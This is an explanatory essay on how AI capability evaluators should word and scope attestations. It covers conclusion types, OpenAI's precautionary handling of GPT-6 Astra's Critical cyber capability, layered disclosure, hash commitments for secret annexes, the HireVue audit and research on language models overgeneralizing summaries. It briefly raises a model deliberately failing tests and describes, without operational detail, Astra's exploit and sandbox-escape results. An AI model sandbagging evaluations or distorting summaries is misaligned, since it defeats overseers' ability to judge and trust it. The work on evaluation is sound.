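A **restricted conclusion** covers only what the evaluator tested. It suits work that the parties agreed to keep narrow. Brundage and colleagues give an example for the lowest of their four levels of assurance, in which an auditor with three weeks and ordinary programming access "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Stating the time limit and type of access helps, but "found no evidence" is true both of an auditor who searched hard and of one who barely looked. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that work at this level can't detect capabilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out. The evaluator should also report how many tasks the model tried and how many it failed.

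A **qualified conclusion** makes a claim about the whole "except for the possible effects of" a named gap. If the gap is an entire domain, this is logically close to a restricted conclusion about the remaining domains. But a qualified conclusion also implies that the evaluator examined everything else, so it makes sense only with a reference list that defines "everything else". It works best for a gap inside a domain. If an evaluator ran all the agreed cyber tests except those in Russian, a reader can easily separate that exception from the rest of the conclusion.

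A **disclaimer** states that the evaluator reaches no overall conclusion. It is appropriate when the engagement was supposed to cover the whole list but too much of it went untested.

Under a **precautionary presumption**, a developer or regulator treats a capability as present until testing rules it out. This is a rule for action, not a finding, so an evaluator can report that the rule applies but shouldn't present it as a test result. Its cost depends on how widely people apply it. Suppose that protections cost *C* and would fully prevent a harm of size *H*, and that the capability is present with probability *p*. The presumption is worth its cost when

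*p* × *H* > *C*

If an untested domain has a 30% chance of being dangerous, precautions are justified when the potential harm is more than about 3.3 times their cost. For a far-fetched threat with a 0.1% chance, the harm has to be more than 1,000 times the cost. A regulator can therefore presume danger in biology without presuming it for every imaginable threat.

### GPT-6 Astra in August 2026

OpenAI applied something like this presumption to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

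A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network and tool access, and monitored all its agentic uses for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Without such a requirement, a developer would have to decide afresh each time, with a release date approaching, and would find it easier to wait for more evidence before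 acting.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred only to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the finding on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training (contamination), so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in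 a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI's (2026) system card describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. The results are strong evidence of a dangerous capability, and no gap in testing other domains could overturn them. But they don't let an outsider confirm every part of that level's definition, because the first condition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI's post describes success against only a few. The classification remains the company's own judgement, which it kept when it released the model.

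The presumption looks wise in hindsight, since a company that had waited for proof would have handled a Critical model under weaker controls for 25 days. It is harder to judge how much delay the presumption caused, since OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack.

Astra is only a partial precedent for untested domains, because OpenAI had tested the model and couldn't rule out the capability after it did alarmingly well in early tests. A full precautionary presumption would have required the same controls even if OpenAI had no cyber results. Few developers are likely to adopt that presumption voluntarily, so a regulator would probably have to impose it.

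### Refused access and adverse inferences

Developers can also create a gap in testing by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses without adequate justification, and that there be a fair process for settling disputes. They describe this as consistent with established practice, citing ISA 705 as an example.

ISA 705 doesn't support an adverse inference, if that means concluding that the withheld evidence was bad. A refusal to provide evidence can lead an auditor to qualify the opinion, disclaim one or withdraw, but not to give an adverse opinion on that basis. The closest support in the standard is that the auditor may treat the refusal as a sign of higher fraud risk, which is weaker than concluding that the accounts are false.

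The proposal does address a real problem. A developer that suspects its model would fail the biology tests can expect an adverse conclusion if it allows them, but at worst a disclaimer if it refuses. Refusing is the better choice unless a disclaimer would also harm the developer. A disclaimer of its accounts can do serious harm to a company that needs a lender's trust, but an AI developer may be able to release its model anyway.

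Brundage and colleagues don't specify what auditors should infer, and the phrase could mean three different things. An evaluator might report that the model has the capability, which would be wrong because nobody has tested for it. A reader might raise their estimate of the danger, which is reasonable if developers with something to hide refuse testing more often than others. Or a regulator might require developers to treat the capability as present until they allow the tests.

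The last version would remove the advantage of refusing, and nobody would have to sign a finding they can't support. It needs the dispute process that Brundage and colleagues ask for, because a developer could have good reason to refuse an evaluator with poor security. The evaluator would record the refusal and the developer's reason, then either qualify the overall conclusion or disclaim it.

### Where the comparison with accounts breaks down

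An auditor chooses between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer by judging whether the possible error is pervasive. Evaluators can't simply copy that judgement, because it relies on two things that AI risk lacks.

A company's accounts have a fixed set of statements for a fixed period, so an auditor knows when they have reached the end, but a list of the ways an AI model could cause harm has no known end. Auditors can also compare items in money, whereas no unit exists for calculating that biology makes up, say, 40% of a model's danger and manipulation 10%.

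Leaving out a whole domain does more damage to an attestation than leaving out one modest account does to an audit. A single exception makes the claim "The model reaches no critical threshold" false, and weakness in cyber doesn't cancel strength in biology. A company's accounts, by contrast, may still be fair overall if its inventory figure is wrong by 2%, and an error in one direction can partly cancel an error in the other.

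Evaluators can still keep the purpose of the auditors' test, which is to separate gaps that a reader can set aside from gaps that spoil the whole. A gap in a capability attestation should count as pervasive if any of these is true:

1. It casts doubt on results in every domain. The model may have failed tests on purpose, for example, or the developer may have supplied a different version from the one it released.
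2. It leaves much of the reference list untested. Counting rows is crude, because the rows aren't equally important, but readers can at least check the count.
3. It leaves out a domain that could by itself change the decision to release, buy or permit the model.

Under the third test, a missing domain that has a critical threshold will usually count as pervasive, unless there is good independent reason to think the model is far below that threshold. This strictness follows from the claim being made. Some evaluators will find it excessive, since auditors qualify opinions far more readily than the test would allow, but they can sign a restricted conclusion instead.

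### Choosing a response

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The evaluator finds a dangerous capability | Report it, whatever else is missing |
| The two sides agreed to leave a domain out | Restricted conclusion |
| A planned test failed, but other evidence is sufficient | Ordinary conclusion that discloses the substitution |
| The agreed work has a gap that is material but not pervasive | Qualified conclusion |
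| The agreed work has a pervasive gap | Disclaimer |
| The developer refused access without good reason | Qualified conclusion or disclaimer, with the refusal on record |
| Someone must act before the tests are complete, and the possible harm is severe | Precautionary presumption, alongside any of the above |

For a worked case, take the evaluator with five domains again. They agreed with the developer to test all five. The developer then declined to supply a version of the model without safeguards, which the biology and chemistry tests needed. The same facts could appear in four wordings:

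> **Restricted conclusion.** The model did not reach the critical threshold in our tests of cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control. We reach no conclusion about biology, chemistry or the model as a whole.

> **Qualified conclusion.** The developer did not supply a version without safeguards, so we could not test biology or chemistry. Except for the possible effects of this limitation, the model reaches no critical threshold in the five domains on our list.

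> **Disclaimer.** The developer engaged us to determine whether the model reaches a critical threshold in any of five domains. We do not express a conclusion. The developer did not supply a version without safeguards, so we could not test biology or chemistry, and a critical capability in either would change the answer.

> Testing has not ruled out a critical capability in biology or chemistry. Under the rules that apply to this model, the developer must treat the model as having reached both thresholds until testing rules them out. This is a precautionary presumption, not a finding that the model has reached them.

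The disclaimer fits these facts best because two of the five domains are untested, and a bad result in either could stop the release. The qualified wording is accurate, but a hurried reader would remember "no critical threshold" and forget the exception. If a regulator has a presumption rule, the fourth wording can follow the disclaimer.

The evaluator also has three sound results that readers might want. As with auditors' piecemeal opinions, it is safer to publish these in a separate report than in the disclaimer. The restricted wording would suit that report if the evaluator adds that the original plan included biology and chemistry and that the developer withheld the model needed to test them.

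## Publishing the scope of secret tests without misleading readers

An evaluator who publishes those three results must also decide how much to reveal about the tests behind them. Naming a threat model may show attackers which routes to harm experts fear most, and naming a gap may show them where nobody has examined the model. But if the evaluator hides the gap, an official may approve the model in the mistaken belief that someone tested for it.

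### What attackers could learn

Attackers learn very little from a scope statement that lists only domains. The EU Code's four risks are public, so attackers can already see what experts worry about. An entry such as "biology: not tested" does reveal something new, but it isn't evidence that the model is good at biology, and an attacker who can use the model can test that directly. An official reading the statement usually has no other way to learn that a domain wasn't tested.

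A more detailed scope statement can be more useful to an attacker, especially one with few attempts. Suppose a model's safeguards have one weak spot, equally likely to be in any of ten areas, and the developer closes an attacker's account after two suspicious attempts. An attacker who picks two areas at random finds the weak spot 20% of the time. If the scope statement reveals that evaluators tested eight of the ten areas thoroughly and found nothing, the attacker is certain to find it by trying the other two.

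This calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't care which area the weak spot is in. That is unlikely if the areas are whole domains, because someone who wants to break into a bank gains little from a weak spot in biology. It is much more plausible if the areas are routes within one domain, because the attacker can use any route that works. Evaluators therefore have good reason to publish which domains they tested and which they didn't, and to keep some of the threat models confidential.

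For tests that try to get round a model's safeguards, the Canadian AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to analyse what others could infer from information before sharing it. An evaluator can do the same for a gap by asking whether disclosing it would help an attacker who already knows the EU Code's list and can use the model. Naming a whole domain will almost never help such an attacker, though an exception might be a kind of harm that isn't yet on any public list. The evaluator could then report "one further domain, which we do not name" and tell the regulator which one it is.

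An entry such as "tested, result withheld" can also reveal the result if evaluators withhold only alarming results, so they should decide what to withhold before they run the tests.

### Three layers of readers

The Canadian institute recommends "layered disclosure", in which the amount of detail depends on the reader. The table shows the institute's advice for three groups of readers, with an example of what each group might learn about scope.

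| Reader | What the institute recommends | Example for scope |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the results, with as little risk of misuse as possible | Cyber tested, biology not tested, and the reason |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight bodies | More sensitive information, under suitable controls | The threat models tested and left out |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so that it can make the model safer | Where the model's safeguards failed |

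If test questions are too dangerous to publish, the Canadian AI Safety Institute still wants the public to learn how the evaluator created and validated them and what they contain in general terms, and possibly to see some made-up examples. That would let an outside biologist judge, without seeing the real questions, whether the evaluator had consulted the right kind of expert.

Each of the three layers should give its readers what they need for their own decisions, rather than everything in the previous layer plus more. A developer needs to know how someone got past its safeguards, but it shouldn't have the private test questions, because it might train on them. A regulator might need the questions to judge whether the tests were any good.

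The advice is not yet an agreed standard. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists it among the posts that members of the international network wrote on open questions, separately from the guidance they agreed on. The Canadian institute doesn't specify which parts of a scope statement belong in which layer, so the last column of the table is only one way to apply the advice.

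### What makes a summary fair

Brundage and colleagues divide readers differently. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. Everyone else would get the company's own summary, with the auditor's attestation that it is fair. Arbitrators, or eventually a standard-setting body, would settle disputes about what to redact.

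The auditor's attestation is valuable because the company benefits from a flattering summary, and outsiders can't compare the summary with the full report. But Brundage and colleagues don't define "fair". Every sentence of a summary could be true even if the company left out that nobody tested biology.

Auditors' idea of materiality suggests that a summary is unfair if someone deciding whether to release, buy or permit the model could reasonably decide differently after reading the full report. Leaving out the biology gap would usually make a summary unfair, but leaving out the number of cyber exercises might not.

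Brundage and colleagues also seem inconsistent about whether the scope should be public. In a footnote about audit contracts, they write that it would often be inappropriate to publicly disclose details such as an audit's scope, although readers need to know who performs an assessment, when, why and how. A few pages later, they want outsiders to have "a public standardized summary of scope, assurance level, and conclusions."

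The two passages are compatible if the details are things like threat models and tasks, and the summary covers only risk categories. This is probably the intended reading, since the footnote concerns details and the later passage asks only for a summary. But neither passage defines the boundary between details and summary, so a developer that wanted to hide a gap could cite the footnote.

A standard form could require every summary to include the domain-level scope table. Without the table, a reader could know who tested the model, when, why and how, but not whether the tests covered a domain such as biology.

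### Committing to a secret annex

Evaluators who keep their list of threat models confidential could also secretly change it after something goes wrong. For instance, if a model helped someone carry out an attack, its evaluator might be tempted to produce a scope annex that marks that kind of attack "not tested".

An evaluator can rule this out with a cryptographic commitment. It relies on a hash function, which is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The evaluator can use it as follows:

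1. Write the confidential annex and calculate its hash.
2. Print the hash in the public attestation.
3. Give the annex to a trusted reader, such as a regulator, or publish it once it is no longer sensitive.
4. Let the reader calculate the hash of the annex and compare it with the printed one.

If the two hashes match, the reader has the same annex that the evaluator committed to.

This simple version fails when the annex is easy to guess. Suppose it is a standard form that lists ten domains and marks each one "tested" or "not tested". The number of ways to fill in the form is

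2^10 = 1,024

Anyone can fill in the form all 1,024 ways, calculate each hash and see which one matches the attestation. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) similarly warned that a laptop could hash all billion possible Social Security numbers within minutes. The ten-domain form has about a million times fewer possibilities. In 2024, the FTC repeated that guessing defeats hashes of data such as phone numbers and email addresses, but noted that secure hash functions have valid uses in security.

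More detailed marks would not solve the problem. If each of the ten domains could be marked "tested" or with one of six reasons for a gap, there would be 7^10 ways to fill in the form, or about 282 million, which is still fewer than the number of possible Social Security numbers.

The solution is to add a long random value to the annex before calculating the hash. The value might be a record of 256 coin tosses, which has about 10^77 possible outcomes. To check a guess about the ten domains, someone would also have to guess all 256 tosses. The evaluator keeps the value secret but gives it to the trusted reader with the annex, so that the reader can repeat the calculation.

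An evaluator who wants to show a reader one domain and keep the others secret needs a separate hash for each domain, each made with a different random value. If they used the same value for every domain, a reader who received it for cyber could work out the biology entry in two guesses.

A commitment proves only that the evaluator hasn't changed the annex since publishing the hash. It doesn't prove any of the following:

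- **That the annex is true.** An evaluator can commit to a list of tests they never ran.
- **That it is complete.** The list may leave out a test that went badly.
- **That anyone will ever see it.** The evaluator may refuse to hand it over or lose the random value.
- **That it is the only version.** An evaluator could publish hashes of two different annexes in different places and later reveal whichever is more convenient.

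Evaluators can reduce the last two risks by printing a single hash in the signed attestation and naming a regulator that already holds the annex and the random value. The regulator can also check some of the annex against the evaluator's records. If the evaluator also published a hash of the test plan before starting work, the regulator could compare the plan with the final annex and spot any missing tests.

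A hash tells today's reader nothing about what the evaluator tested, so it can't replace a public list of domains. The attestation might put the two together like this:

> We tested cyber offence and did not test biology, chemistry, loss of control or manipulation. Our cyber threat models are in a confidential annex, whose hash appears below. The national regulator holds the annex and the random value needed to check it against the hash.

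### HireVue's narrow audit

A company can quote an audit's conclusion without the scope statement, even when that statement is complete and public. In 2020 HireVue, an American company whose software helps employers screen job applicants, hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to look for unfairness and bias. ORCAA examined one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored applicants in eight areas, such as communication and problem solving, based on their recorded answers and performance in games.

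*Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), by the consultancy ORCAA, states near the beginning that the work was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms". ORCAA did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue builds for individual clients, and it considered the accuracy of the scores only in relation to fairness and bias. It had also encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging use for the audit, so the one it examined was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

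On a later page, ORCAA gave its main finding: "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In context, "the assessments" meant the ready-made ones for early-career applicants. When HireVue (2021) quoted the finding in a press release that January, it replaced "The" with "[HireVue]", which made the finding appear to cover all of the company's assessments.

The next sentence of the release mentioned early-career applicants, but HireVue called the assessment "a representative use case", which contradicts the auditor's caution.

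The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that articles in three publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, said that turning the analysis into marketing undermined the legitimacy of the whole field. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* adds that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the report, which contained no analysis of the software's code or training data. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reports that the auditors had instead reviewed documents, tried the platform as applicants would and interviewed people with a stake in it.

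HireVue rejected the criticism. It told The Markup that it had made the report publicly available and specified in the release that the audit covered one scenario. Its chief data scientist said that the company hadn't limited the auditors' access, that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the chosen use overlapped substantially with the assessments most applicants take.

If that last claim is true, "representative" may have been a defensible description. But that was HireVue's opinion, and readers of the release would have assumed the auditor shared it. The fair-summary proposal would have helped, because ORCAA would have had to approve the word before HireVue could call the release a fair summary. The case shows how a limit can disappear, but nobody measured how many readers the release misled.

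### Seals that don't state their basis

American regulators have dealt with a similar problem in environmental marketing, where shoppers see a green seal on a product that passed a certifier's test and assume the test covered much more than it did. The FTC's guidance on environmental claims, the Green Guides, has a section on such seals, which eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval* reproduces.

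The FTC says a seal that doesn't convey its basis likely implies a general environmental benefit. Sellers are highly unlikely to be able to support such a broad claim, so the FTC tells them not to use these seals. Sellers who use an independent certifier must still support every claim the seal reasonably conveys.

One example in the eCFR text closely resembles the cyber attestation. An independent certifier, EarthSmart, correctly finds that a product meets its standard for low chemical emissions during use, but the product has no other particular environmental benefits. The FTC would consider a plain "EarthSmart" seal deceptive, because shoppers would likely think the certifier had approved the product for far-reaching environmental benefits. The seller can correct this by printing next to the seal that it refers only to chemical emissions, or the certifier can say so in the seal itself.

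In another example, a certifier awards a seal after examining 35 attributes, too many to print on a bottle of window cleaner. The FTC would accept a short statement that virtually all products affect the environment, with a link to a web page describing what the certifier evaluated. It considers the link appropriate because shoppers don't need the extra information to avoid being misled.

An evaluator with a long scope statement can put the full list of tasks and tools on a linked page, provided that the sentence readers see first would not mislead someone who never follows the link. "The model reaches no critical threshold (see scope)" would mislead that reader, while "The model did not reach the critical cyber threshold" is much less misleading.

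*"Green" Certifications and Seals Do Not Have FTC Approval* (2015) reports that FTC staff also sent warning letters that September to five providers of environmental seals and 32 businesses that displayed them. The Green Guides don't apply to claims about AI capabilities, but an evaluator who designs a badge for developers to display should expect some of the blame if the badge misleads people.

### How language models drop limits

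Many readers will ask a chatbot to summarise the attestation and never see its wording. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models keep the limits of scientific findings when summarising research. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, with 4,300 based on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 based on 100 full medical articles.

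They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things:

- It described whole categories without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported results in the present tense, as if they held beyond the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

They then checked whether the models produced broad conclusions more often than the original texts did. In one example, researchers had found that a diabetes drug, at two particular doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients.

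The next table shows, for each of several models, the share of its summaries of medical abstracts that contained a broad conclusion. A broad conclusion appeared in 20% of the original abstracts.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

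Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across the abstract summaries, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, but they didn't test this explanation.

They also compared the models' summaries with experts' summaries of the same medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common. For example, a rise from 20% to 65% makes broad conclusions 3.25 times as common but multiplies their odds by about 7.4. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original articles, but the experts were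 specialists writing for other specialists. Press officers might do worse, as HireVue's release suggests.

These figures don't measure the chance that a chatbot will drop "we did not test biology". The study counted changes as small as "did not" becoming "does not", and the limits the scientists had stated were mostly about patients, doses and periods, not untested subjects. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't check whether the broader claims were true. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

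Later work doesn't settle whether current models are better at this. *Gavel* (2026) compared twelve models on summaries of legal cases and found that they left out relevant information more often than they made things up. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated broad, unquantified scientific claims more highly than either experts or laypeople did. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that GPT-5 was not meaningfully more faithful to its source than GPT-4o. All three appeared before GPT-6 Astra, and none measured whether a summary keeps a statement of what was not tested.

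### Rules for drafting

These findings support several rules for writing an attestation that other people will quote and summarise:

1. Put the main exclusion in the same sentence as the conclusion. ORCAA's limits were on an earlier page, so HireVue could quote the finding without them.
2. Name the version and domain in that sentence, instead of relying on words like "the model" or "the assessments". HireVue could replace "the" because the sentence didn't name what it referred to.
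3. Use the past tense. "Did not reach the threshold in our tests" describes an event, while "does not reach the threshold" sounds like a permanent fact. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the past tense for summaries of research.
4. Don't offer a badge or short label unless it states what the evaluator tested.
5. Require the developer to quote the conclusion in full and to get the evaluator's approval for any summary.
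6. Let anyone read the public version without signing an agreement.

Applied to the specimen of a cyber-only attestation, the first three rules might give:

> Version 2.1, which we tested for cyber offence but not for biology or chemistry, did not reach the critical cyber threshold in our tests.

The exclusion is between the subject and the verb, so a company can't remove it without visibly altering the quotation. The sentence is harder to read than one with the exclusion at the end, and six exclusions would make it unreadable. An evaluator with many exclusions could keep the one or two most likely to change a reader's decision in this sentence and put the rest in the next.

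No evidence from readers of capability attestations supports any of the six rules. The first plausibly protects against selective quotation, but the diabetes example suggests that it protects less well against paraphrase. The researchers had put the doses and the 26 weeks in the same sentence as their finding, and the model still dropped them. The past tense has the same weakness, since models often changed it to the present.

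Before publishing, evaluators can easily test their wording by showing a draft to people who know nothing about the work and asking a factual question, such as "Did the evaluator test biology?" This is better than asking whether they understood the draft, because people can misread it and still be confident that they understood.

Evaluators could also ask several popular chatbots for one-sentence summaries of the draft and count how many keep the exclusion. If all 20 summaries from one chatbot kept it, the one-sided 95% upper bound on how often the same version would drop the exclusion, given similar requests, would be about 14%. If several summaries dropped it, they could reword the exclusion and test again.
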